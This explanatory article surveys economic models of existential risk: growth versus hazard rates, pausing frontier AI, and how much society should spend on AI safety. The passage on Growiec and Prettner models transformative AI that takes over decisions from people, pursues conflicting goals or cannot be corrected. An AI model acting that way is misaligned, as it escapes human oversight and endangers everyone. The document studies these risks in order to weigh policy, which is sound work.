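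Stopping progress altogether would be fatal in the end, because the hazard rate would stay above zero forever. Going backwards wouldn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If they repeated the century often enough, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

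Stopping growth may take a long time to prove worse, though. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion of the model, objects that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and growth would first raise it to a very high peak. In the two-century example, a society that stopped forever at a risk of 0.1% a year would be at least as likely to be alive as the original one at every date for the first 600 years, and less likely after that. The case against stopping is therefore strongest for someone who cares a lot about what happens many centuries from now.

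The argument also works only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero, because otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed. It therefore depends on the time of perils hypothesis. The philosopher David Thorstad says people have mostly asserted this hypothesis without defending it much, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that this simple version of the model gives no reason to believe the hypothesis.

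### A society that buys more safety as it grows richer

Their reason for expecting a safer future is that richer people will pay more for safety. They imagine a planner who chooses what fraction $x$ of the consumption that technology makes possible people will actually enjoy. If $x$ is 1, they enjoy all of it. A lower $x$ stands for sacrifices such as a ban on a risky production method or money spent on detecting pandemics. The hazard rate is

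$$\delta = \bar\delta\, A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}$$

where $\bar\delta$ is a constant, $\alpha$ is how strongly technology raises the danger if policy stays the same, and $\beta$ is how strongly sacrifices reduce it. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2. If technology doubles and the planner halves $x$, people consume as much as before, but the hazard rate falls by half. A society can therefore become safer by spending the proceeds of growth on safety, without growing poorer. This works only if $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume. Otherwise no policy could save humanity unless consumption fell towards zero.

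The planner discounts the future and has no special concern for distant generations. While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly, so the planner accepts each new technology and the hazard rate rises. As they grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. At some point the planner begins to cut $x$, and eventually the hazard rate falls. This rise and fall is the existential risk Kuznets curve, named after a similar curve for pollution, which in many accounts rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people can afford to clean up.

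Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more, which economists measure with a number called $\gamma$. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more dollar if $\gamma$ is 1, and cuts it by almost two thirds if $\gamma$ is 1.5. In this model, humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if $\gamma$ is above 1. At exactly 1, the hazard rate still falls towards zero, but so slowly that the risks add up without limit.

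Trammell and Aschenbrenner ran a simulation with $\gamma$ at 1.5, a typical estimate in macroeconomics, and growth of 2% a year. It starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and sets the present hazard rate at about 0.1% a year. The rate rises for roughly another 25 years, to just under 0.2%, and then declines very slowly. With these settings, it falls by 0.4% a year in the long run, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. This isn't a forecast, because they picked some of the settings to make the graph easy to read.

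Besides shortening this society's exposure to risk, growth makes people rich enough to be cautious sooner, and the prospect of a better future gives the planner more reason to protect it now. The benefit is still modest, since a sudden leap of ten years' worth of technology raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. A programme that cut the hazard rate by 2.6% at every date would raise it as much without changing the pace of progress.

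### When inventing is the dangerous part

Everything so far concerns state risk. Transition risk comes once with each new technology, so the total doesn't depend on how quickly the technologies arrive. If a society has to get through ten inventions, each with a 3% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving all ten is 74% whether they take a decade or a century. Faster progress would only make any disaster happen sooner. The economist Charles Jones has built models of risky technology that work this way.

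A real society would face both kinds of risk. If it faces a 0.5% risk each year for a century, as well as a 3% risk from each of the ten inventions, its chance of surviving is about 45%. Doubling the speed raises that to 57% if the risk per invention stays the same. But researchers in a hurry might skip tests, or a government might have to deal with two crises at once. If the risk per invention rises above about 5.4%, the faster society is less likely to survive than the slower one.

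Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this effect with an exponent, $\zeta$ (zeta). Transition risk at each technology level is proportional to

$$\dot A^{\,\zeta - 1}$$

if policy doesn't change. When $\zeta$ is 1, speed makes no difference. When it is below 1, speed reduces transition risk, and when it is above 1, speed increases it. Nobody has measured $\zeta$, and it probably differs between technologies. Ten teams working separately on ten safe vaccines may be no more dangerous than one team working on them in turn, while ten companies racing to build the same powerful machine may be much more dangerous.

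If $\zeta$ is 2, the risk per invention grows roughly in proportion to speed. In the example with both kinds of risk, the safest speed is then about 1.3 times the original. If the state risk were 0.1% a year instead of 0.5%, the safest speed would be a little under 0.6 times the original, so the society should slow down. Whether speeding up or slowing down is safer therefore depends on $\zeta$ and the state risk, and nobody knows either number.

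A planner's response may still make faster progress safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once a society is making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration can lower transition risk even when $\zeta$ is somewhat above 1. This is partly because one safety measure can cover several experiments. A city that monitors its sewage for new diseases can protect itself against two risky laboratories for the same cost as one, although each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their equation exaggerates the savings, and conclude only that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous.

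The paper's message has changed as transition risk has become more prominent in it. Aschenbrenner (2020) concluded that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. In that version, people divided their labour and research between consumption and safety. The December 2024 version, written with Trammell, replaced those two sectors with a single path of technology and a planner, and added the analysis of transition risk. By its estimates, ten years stuck at today's level of technology would lower the chance of survival, but only by about two thirds of a percentage point.

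In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes cumulative risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026) adds that the safest rate can be finite, so progress could also be too fast. If the safest rate is above zero, stopping growth forever would not minimize risk, but slowing down still might, because the safest rate could be lower than the present one. The newsletter therefore goes too far when it takes the paper to mean that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely.

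### When safety does not keep up

The result about state risk applies to a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own example of how an unbalanced one can be disastrous. Dangerous technology $A$ speeds up, but a set of safety policies and tools keeps improving at its old pace. The hazard rate is

$$\delta_t = \frac{A_t}{(1+t)^2}$$

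where the bottom of the fraction represents safety, which depends only on the calendar. Suppose that technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$. The cumulative risk over all time is then 2, which gives about a 14% chance of survival. Now speed technology up so that it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$. The hazard rate still falls towards zero, but too slowly, and the cumulative risk becomes infinite. An acceleration has turned a small chance of survival into none.

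This is the earlier argument about slow institutions in mathematical form. The simple model and the counterexample give different results because safety is assumed to come with technology in the first and with time in the second. Real protection depends on both. Better vaccines come from research, but trust between governments may take years to build however good the research is.

Another difficulty is that no such planner exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of speed, but they think policy would have to fail badly and for a long time. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments' response to existential risk is far from optimal even by the standards of people who discount the future. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly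 a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure leaves out most of what matters, such as the cost of regulation and spending on protection against smaller disasters that also helps against larger ones.

Wealth may not fix the failure if rivalry causes it. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the early version, one commenter argues that countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. A country that gives up a weapon may get a stronger enemy, unlike the planner, who gives up some consumption and gets a safer world in return. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about companies racing to build artificial general intelligence. In its model, the risk depends on market structure and institutions as well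 as on technical problems.

The historical evidence is inconclusive. Rich countries spend more on clean air and safe workplaces than they did when they were poor, as the planner would. But the people who pay for clean air in a city also breathe it, while most of the benefit of preventing human extinction goes to foreigners and people not yet born. And some rich countries, including the United States, Britain and France, still keep nuclear weapons.

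### Does progress bring forward the end?

Faster progress could change how much good life people have before a catastrophe, even if it left the chance of one unchanged. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks what would happen if science, technology, culture and morals all moved a year ahead of where they would have been. Life has tended to improve, so the usual answer is that everyone from then on would be a little better off. Ord argues that the answer depends on what eventually ends humanity.

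Suppose humanity has five decades left, and the quality of life in them is 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, for a total of 60. Advancing progress by a decade skips the first of these. If an asteroid will destroy humanity at a fixed date, people still get five decades, the last with a quality of 15, and the total rises to 65. But if humanity's own technology will destroy it once it reaches a certain level, the end also comes a decade sooner, and people get only 11, 12, 13 and 14, a total of 50. Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better, because the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

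Faster progress wouldn't change the timing of asteroids, supervolcanoes or the death of the sun, but it might bring nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow build-up of bureaucracy sooner. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he doesn't argue that progress is bad. He objects that people who praise faster progress rarely consider whether it could bring humanity's end sooner. We can't tell from the long record of rising living standards, because that record would look the same if progress had also been shortening humanity's future.

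State risk falls between Ord's two cases. A society that must pass through a dangerous period enters it sooner if it hurries, but also leaves it sooner, so its expected future may get longer. Hurrying is purely harmful only when reaching a particular level of technology causes the catastrophe, as with one of Bostrom's black balls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would say that speed makes no difference in that case, since the catastrophe happens either way, but Ord would count the years lost because it happens sooner.

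Progress could also lengthen the future by protecting people from asteroids and volcanoes. Ord doubts that this could justify faster progress in general, because natural risks are small and progress seems to have brought larger ones. If speeding up all kinds of progress did turn out to be bad, he thinks its advocates should instead promote the right kinds, which might be moral and institutional. This might even mean delaying some science and technology.

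### Speeding up some technologies and not others

That alternative is called differential technological development: speeding protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of changing the overall pace. Bostrom put the idea forward in 2002, and Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft turned it into an equation. In that draft the hazard rate is proportional to

$$\frac{C^{\varepsilon}}{H^{\beta}}$$

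where $C$ is total consumption and $H$ is the total supply of safety goods, such as secure laboratories or locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If both exponents are 1, doubling consumption and safety together leaves the hazard rate where it was, while doubling safety alone cuts it in half. If $\varepsilon$ is 1.2 and $\beta$ is 1, doubling both raises the hazard rate by about 15%. Society would then have to keep moving effort into safety just to avoid becoming more dangerous. Aschenbrenner describes the gap between the two exponents as a measure of how fragile the world is.

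Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022 as a principle for governments and research funders. They distinguish technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, such as a lock on a warhead, from those that defend against its effects, such as a vaccine, and those that replace it, such as solar panels in place of a coal plant. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for a similar policy under the name "d/acc", in which the "d" stands for defence, among other things. He wanted people to build technologies that favour defenders without giving a central authority more power.

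Von Neumann's doubt that anyone could separate good technology from bad applies to all of these plans. Knowing how a virus infects cells, for example, is useful for making both vaccines and weapons. Von Neumann also objected to bans in general, and in a passage that Clancy quotes, he called the prohibition of technology "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age".

His doubt is a strong objection to a plan to keep dangerous technology out of the world forever, but differential development can succeed just by changing the order in which technologies arrive. For example, a vaccine factory could open three years before the method for making a new virus spreads. Some technologies are also easier than others to classify as protective or dangerous. Better air filters in public buildings help defenders far more than attackers, while a general tool for designing proteins may help both equally.

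### The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

In 2026 several people close to AI development called for slowing the development of the most advanced systems. In August the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published proposals called *How to Pace the US Frontier*. In September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), Amodei argued that slower gains in capability could allow a year or two for testing AI systems, understanding how they work and making them pursue the goals their developers intend.

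The AI Futures Project listed four options. Companies could temporarily stop improving their best models. They could reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and for published safety research. They could use only older models, perhaps nine months behind, to do their own AI research. Or outside assessors could enforce a limit on the existential risk each company causes, for example 1% a month.

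The main result of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is about technology as a whole, though some readers have taken it as an argument against any such plan. *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter *Faster, please!*, concludes from the model that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". But a policy that slows frontier AI while vaccines, batteries and safety research continue is closer to differential development than to a general slowdown. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their paper is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the ways growth makes society safe in their model.

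The length of the delay matters too. Suppose that advanced AI would end every other existential danger, and that those dangers amount to 0.1% a year. Waiting one year for AI would then add about 0.1 percentage points of risk. If the year's work cut the risk from AI itself from 5% to 4.5%, that reduction would be five times the risk added by waiting. A 40-year delay would add almost four percentage points, so even eliminating the risk from AI would only slightly outweigh it. The argument against stagnation therefore applies much more strongly to an indefinite ban than to a one-year pause.

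Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has applied the distinction between state and transition risk to these proposals. His model covers the period between an AI system that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. The hazard rate is

$$\lambda = \left[\,h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\,\right] e^{-S}$$

where $F$ is the capability of the best model and $\dot F$ is the speed at which it improves. The first term, $h(F)$, is the danger of having such a model in the world, and the second is the danger of moving on to a stronger one. Safety knowledge, $S$, reduces both. Slowing down adds months of exposure to existing models and does nothing about the danger of each step, unless researchers use those months to learn something that protects people later.

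Slowing down can therefore do harm if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's scenario, limiting research on new capabilities to 7.7% of a company's computing power, instead of half, stretches the period from 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, this limit raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making companies use older models for research raises it by 16.8 points, because most of that delay comes near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous.

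An early pause looks very good if safety research is productive. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's estimates that the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and that outside safety assessments could lower it to about 40%. He treats those assessments as a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates that each month of research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger to produce the same reduction. Because he assumes the fall from 75% to 40%, it isn't evidence that a pause would work.

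Gan's numbers are more useful for estimating how little research would have to achieve to justify a pause. In his scenario, the hazard from the first models is about 0.24% a month during a pause, and the later hazard is almost 600 times as large in total. A short pause at the start would therefore lower the total risk if each month of research removed more than about 0.17% of the later hazard, about a fiftieth of what he assumes. This threshold would be the same if the total risk were 5% instead of 75%, because the hazard during the pause and the later hazard would shrink in the same proportion. It does depend on early models being much safer than later ones, and on what researchers learn from them still being useful when the later ones arrive.

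For the same reason, a pause can come too late. Three quarters of the danger in the scenario falls in the last three months, when capability is rising fastest and waiting means living with a very dangerous model. But researchers may learn more by studying stronger models. When Gan assumes that they do, and that old knowledge partly goes out of date, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves to about the ninth month.

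A pause also lets computing power accumulate. In the scenario, a company returns from an early pause with more chips and passes quickly through the later, more dangerous levels. This lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything during the pause, because the world spends less time with each dangerous model. The result assumes that the danger of each step doesn't depend on how quickly the company takes it ($\zeta = 1$). If rapid steps are more dangerous, the burst of progress after a pause could cancel or reverse the benefit.

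Rivals limit how long anyone can wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country's closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan asks whether a regulator could promise to delay no milestone by more than that year and also to keep the danger under a fixed monthly limit, which is close to the one in the AI Futures Project's example. Without any protection, the danger from the final model would be about 57 times the limit. Safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take at least 17 months with all of a company's computing power. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator can't keep both promises under any policy.

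Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Inspectors would find it hard to tell safety research from work that also makes models more capable, which is a practical version of von Neumann's problem of separating the two. A company could meet its quota of safety research with work that mostly speeds up its next model, and the pause would then cause delay without adding much protection.

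## How much progress is worth giving up for safety?

In most economic models of this question, a rich society should give up a good deal of progress to avoid even a small risk of extinction, unless the progress would also help people live much longer. If a government pauses AI development or moves researchers from new products to safety, people earn less than they otherwise would and cures arrive later. Economists judge how much of this loss is worth accepting by looking at what people already pay to avoid smaller risks of death.

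### Safety as a luxury

Economists call something a luxury if people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. Charles Jones (2016) argued in *Life and Growth* that safety is a luxury in this sense. A third television adds less to a person's life than the first did, but an extra year of life lets them enjoy everything they already own. The more they own, the more that year is worth compared with another television.

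In a 2013 version of *Life and Growth*, Jones starts with a game of Russian roulette. Each generation lives for one period and can choose to do research. The research will probably raise its consumption by a fraction $g$, but has a probability $\pi$ of killing everyone. For small gains, research is worth the risk if

$$g > \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}$$

Here $u(c)$ is the well-being, or utility, that people get from consuming $c$, and $u'(c)$ is the utility that one more unit of consumption would add. The last fraction is the value of a period of life, measured in periods of consumption. Suppose research raises consumption by 2% and a period of life is worth six periods of consumption. The generation should then accept a risk of up to about one in 300. If its grandchildren are richer and value a period of life at 12 periods of consumption, they should accept a risk of only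 about one in 600 for the same gain. They might therefore be right to stop research that their grandparents were right to do, even though it has become no more dangerous.

How quickly the value of life rises depends on $\gamma$, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same measure. Doubling people's consumption cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter of what it was if $\gamma$ is 2, and to an eighth if it is 3. In the roulette game, research eventually stops for good if $\gamma$ is 1 or more, but can go on forever if $\gamma$ is below 1.

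Since research can also save lives, Jones built a fuller model in which scientists can work either on consumption goods or on safety. As people get richer, each life becomes more valuable, but there are also fewer deaths left to prevent. Let $\beta$ be the percentage by which the death rate falls when spending on safety rises by 1%. If $\gamma$ is greater than $1 + \beta$, the value of life rises faster than deaths fall, and it is best to keep moving a larger share of scientists into safety. Consumption then grows at 56% of its possible rate, on average, across a range of plausible inputs. Total output, which includes safety goods, does not slow down.

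Jones puts $\beta$ at no more than about 0.3, because American death rates fell by 1.2% a year between 1960 and 2007 while health spending rose by 4.1% a year. A $\gamma$ above roughly 1.3 would therefore move scientists into safety. Many studies of saving, investment and work find values above that, though some find values below 1. Two studies that tracked the value of life over time found that it rose about twice as fast as income, which fits a $\gamma$ of around 2, but a review that compared many separate studies found that it rose more slowly than income.

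Research spending fits the model fairly well. Health's share of American spending on research and development rose from about 7% in 1960 to around 25% in 2007. In a group of eight rich countries, it rose from 9% in 1991 to 16% in 2006. Medical equipment and drugs rose from about 4% of American patents in 1963 to more than 13% in 1999. Clancy adds that the cost of complying with major American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970.

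Jones warns that health is a poor stand-in for safety, since it includes cosmetic surgery and leaves out fences around swimming pools. Medical research may also have grown for other reasons. A bigger problem with applying these figures to existential risk is that patients who pay for heart surgery get the benefit themselves, while reducing existential risk mostly benefits other people. The figures for regulation are more relevant, because rules about factory smoke protect people who never paid for the filters. But most of those people live nearby, can vote and can see the smoke, which makes them more likely to demand protection.

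### How much extinction risk to accept for faster growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) applies the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. He imagines an AI system that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but carries a fixed chance of extinction each year it runs. Society should stop using it when the value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

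In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, or roughly six times average consumption. If the risk is 1% a year, society should run the AI until that multiple reaches ten. With $\gamma$ at 1 the multiple rises very slowly, so people should run the AI for 40 years. They would end up 55 times as rich, after accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With $\gamma$ at 2 they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the risk is 2% a year, they should never switch the AI on, for any $\gamma$ in this range. Jones says he made up both risk figures, but they show how much the answer can change when the risk doubles.

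A little arithmetic shows why $\gamma$ matters so much. Measure consumption so that today's American average is 1. With $\gamma$ at 2, Jones's utility function is then

$$u(c) = 7 - \frac{1}{c}$$

and being dead counts as zero. An average American has a utility of 6 today. Doubling her consumption raises it to 6.5, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. If the alternative were to stay at today's level forever, she should risk at most a one-in-seven chance of death for infinite wealth. With $\gamma$ at 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, and infinite wealth is worth any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and takes it as support for a higher $\gamma$. That is a reasonable response, but it partly chooses the input for the sake of the answer.

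In his second model, people still get richer by 2% a year if they refuse AI, and if they adopt it, they face all of the risk at once. The table gives the highest chance of extinction they should accept. In the columns for longer lives, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
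|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With $\gamma$ at 2 or 3, going from very fast growth to infinite wealth barely changes the acceptable risk, but longer lives raise it greatly, because extra consumption quickly loses value while extra years of life do not. Take someone who faces a 1% chance of dying each year and discounts the future by another 1% a year. Her remaining life is worth 50 years after discounting. If AI halves her death rate, it is worth about 67. A 25% risk of losing those years would bring their expected value back to 50, so she could accept that risk and be no worse off, even if AI added nothing to her income.

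In this model, concern for the distant future can make people more or less cautious. If AI brings only wealth, people who discount the future less should accept less risk, because they have more to lose. But if it also brings longer lives, every future generation gains, which can justify more risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate so that the future counts for much more, the acceptable risk with $\gamma$ at 3 rises from 27% to 91%. Part of this rise comes from assuming that births continue at the same rate, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler case where the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, someone who wants to maximize total well-being should accept a risk of up to 50%.

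These very high numbers depend on a choice between taking the AI now and never having it. If people could get the same cures 20 years later at half the risk, the sensible comparison would be between the lives lost in those 20 years and the risk avoided. Jones accepts that waiting may be best while safety research can still lower the danger. An online extension of his paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option of pausing for safety work and allows for growth without advanced AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

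In the models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones points out that many people feel extinction is worse. Those people would set lower limits on risk.

The tournament's median forecast of extinction by 2100, if human-level AI arrives by 2070, was 6% among AI experts and 1% among superforecasters. With 10% growth, no gain in lifespan and $\gamma$ at 2, the limit of 4.9% falls between these forecasts, so the superforecasters should go ahead and the experts should refuse. If AI doubled lifespans, both groups should go ahead.

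### What to spend against the risk from AI

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. He begins with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output, mostly by limiting their own activity, in response to a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. He claims only that societies have given up this much before, not that 4% was the right amount.

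American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1% chance of death, which is more than the average annual output per person of $85,000. If the danger lies 10 or 20 years away, she could spread the payment over that time and pay 5 to 10% of income a year. That would be right if the money removed the whole risk, so Jones multiplies by an estimate of what the money can achieve. The best share of income $s$ satisfies

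$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times V$$

where $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, $\delta$ is the risk, and $V$ is the value of a remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious guesses of 0.01, 1% and 180, the right side comes to 1.8%.

His full calculation gives a much higher answer, 15.8% of output a year for ten years. It assumes that the risk of extinction over the decade is 1%, that half of this risk can't be removed by any amount of spending, and that spending a year's output would remove half of the rest. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation the size of the present one raises the figure to 29.5%, while halving the assumed risk lowers it to 8.3%.

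| Change to the assumptions | Best yearly spending, share of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% instead of 1% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 20 years, not 10 | 10.2% |

To allow for uncertainty about all of these inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including risks anywhere from zero to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did too little to reduce it. Jones says he can't give the exact right number, Gilson (2026) reported in an article for Stanford's business school.

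The tournament's forecasts lead to opposite answers here too. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, spending should be zero if the risk over the decade is below about 0.24%. The superforecasters' figures for extinction from all causes come to no more than about 0.15% a decade before 2050, so on their view the country should spend nothing. The AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 3% by 2100, or about 0.4% a decade if spread evenly, and at that level spending should be around 5% of output.

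An answer of zero shouldn't be taken literally, though, because Jones assumes that even the first money spent on safety does little. In his standard case, spending 1% of American output, or about $290 billion, removes only about 0.7% of the removable risk, and the first billion is no more effective than the average billion in that 1%. In practice, safety work probably starts with some cheap and useful steps. A programme that removed a thousandth of a 0.1% risk would be worth $3.4 billion to Americans alone, at $10 million a life. It could easily be worth funding even if spending 1% of output would be a waste.

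### Are the benefits of science worth its dangers?

Clancy asks about science in general, and the main danger he considers is engineered viruses. He starts with a philanthropist who makes scientific institutions work better. People become healthier and richer, but someone also learns to make a powerful biological weapon sooner. The timing could matter a great deal if AI, developed separately by companies, would later have supplied a defence, because attackers would then have the weapon before anyone could protect against it.

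He compares an average dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In his preferred model, the dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good, because new knowledge raises incomes and improves health for a long time. He weighs this against the extra deaths that new biological dangers might cause. If there is no chance that civilisation ends, the benefits of science outweigh the harm as long as those dangers kill fewer than about 0.15% of people each year.

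With today's population, 0.15% is more than 12 million extra deaths every year, compared with about 7 million recorded deaths from COVID-19 in total. The tournament's forecasts are well below the break-even level, even though Clancy's estimate of yearly deaths is 20 times as high when he uses the experts' answers as when he uses the superforecasters'. He finds that this conclusion still holds when he changes his assumptions about population growth, the health benefits of science and the date when the danger begins.

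The case for faster science is harder to defend when extinction is possible. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. On the experts' figures, in one version of the model, speeding up science is a mistake if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of the world's present well-being. If the loss rises in proportion to the risk, the threshold would be 14,000 years or more on the superforecasters' figures. On either set of forecasts, someone who thinks humanity has a good chance of lasting a million years could reject faster science, while someone who cares mainly about people alive now and their grandchildren could accept it.

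The disagreement over the value of the future is moral as well as factual, so better forecasts could settle only part of it. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

He also examines worst cases for timing, including one in which it is already too late to stop the dangerous period by pausing science. If the knowledge needed to make such viruses has already spread, a pause would give up new medicines and higher incomes without preventing the attacks, and could make them deadlier by delaying vaccines. A pause would still have some value if further research would make the weapons worse or easier to use. The case for a pause therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from research that nobody has done yet, and general forecasts of pandemic deaths don't separate this from the danger that already exists.

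### Catastrophes that come later

Jones's model of adopting AI has all the risk arrive on one day. Anyone who survives that day is safe and rich. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which they first circulated in 2025, allow for a disaster that comes years afterwards. They consider "transformative" AI, meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than people, and describe the path to disaster as a series of steps:

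$$P = p_1\,p_2\,\bigl[\,1 - (1 - p_3)(1 - p_4)\,\bigr]$$

Here $P$ is the chance of disaster, $p_1$ the chance that such AI arrives, $p_2$ the chance that it then takes over important decisions from people, and $p_3$ the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. The last probability, $p_4$, covers an AI that begins with good goals but cannot be corrected when circumstances change or people discover a mistake. It might, for example, keep expanding an industry after its pollution turned out to be deadly. The part in square brackets is the chance that the AI fails in one of these two ways.

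If the chances that transformative AI arrives, takes over, has bad goals and can't be corrected are each 50%, the total risk is about 19%. If the AI is certain to arrive, with a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of bad goals and a 50% chance of being uncorrectable, the risk is 20%. The risk is almost the same in both cases, but the chance of getting transformative AI that people still control is 25% in the first and 70% in the second. A single figure for the risk therefore isn't enough to decide whether the technology is worth having. Growiec and Prettner invented these probabilities for illustration, not as forecasts.

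They find that a planner who represents humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk. If the risk could not be eliminated, the planner might prefer to do without the technology. In their model, only utility with no upper limit can reverse that preference, and even then the planner would pay a remarkable amount for safety. They conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety. Jones's planner, by contrast, accepts a risk of a few per cent for faster growth even when utility has a limit.

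Their trade-off may be harsher than the real one because they assume that growth can explode only if AI takes over the main decisions, since slow human managers and officials would otherwise hold everything back. On that assumption, the largest benefits come with the danger of extinction. If AI under human control could deliver most of the medical advances and much of the growth, people could get most of what they want without taking the bigger risk, and the case for refusing a takeover would be even stronger.

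### Would faster growth raise the demand for risk research?

Economic growth should make people willing to pay more for safety even if the danger stays the same. With $\gamma$ at 2, a year of life is worth six times average consumption in the United States today and would be worth 13 times if consumption doubled. The share of income that people would pay to remove a given risk would then slightly more than double. Consumption doubles in 35 years if it grows by 2% a year, and in about seven if it grows by 10%. With $\gamma$ at 1, however, the same doubling raises the multiple only from 6 to 6.7, so the share would hardly change. The prediction that growth will increase demand for existential-risk research therefore depends heavily on $\gamma$, which economists have estimated from everyday choices about saving, work and dangerous jobs, without being able to observe how people would choose at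 50 times today's income.

People will pay for research only if it can reduce the danger or improve a decision. The best choice can change completely within the range of current forecasts, so improving decisions may be worth a lot. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 2, AI would bring 10% growth without longer lives, and the risk is equally likely to be 1% (the superforecasters' figure) or 6% (the experts'). The average of 3.5% is below the 4.9% limit, so society should go ahead. But if researchers could find out beforehand which figure was right, society could refuse if it was 6%. That knowledge would be worth as much as removing a 0.6% chance that everyone dies, or almost $60,000 a person at the usual value of life.

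No study will settle the question this clearly. The example also shows when better estimates would be useless. If AI were sure to double lifespans, the limit on acceptable risk would be 29%, and society would go ahead whether the risk was 1% or 6%. Research that only measured the risk wouldn't change that decision, though research that lowered it would still be valuable.

### Governments that don't behave like the planner

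All these models describe what a single, well-informed planner should choose for a society. In *Life and Growth*, Jones says that real economies have taxes, institutions and market failures that the planner does not face, and that existential risks in particular could make private choices differ from good ones.

By Jones's figures, a 1% risk of extinction costs each American $100,000, or about $34 trillion for the country. The head of an AI company who thinks only of her own survival weighs just $100,000 of this against the profits from a new model. Getting richer wouldn't correct her incentives much, because she would still ignore the risk to everyone else. Jones concludes in his paper on spending that the result is almost certainly inefficient without intervention, and he raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

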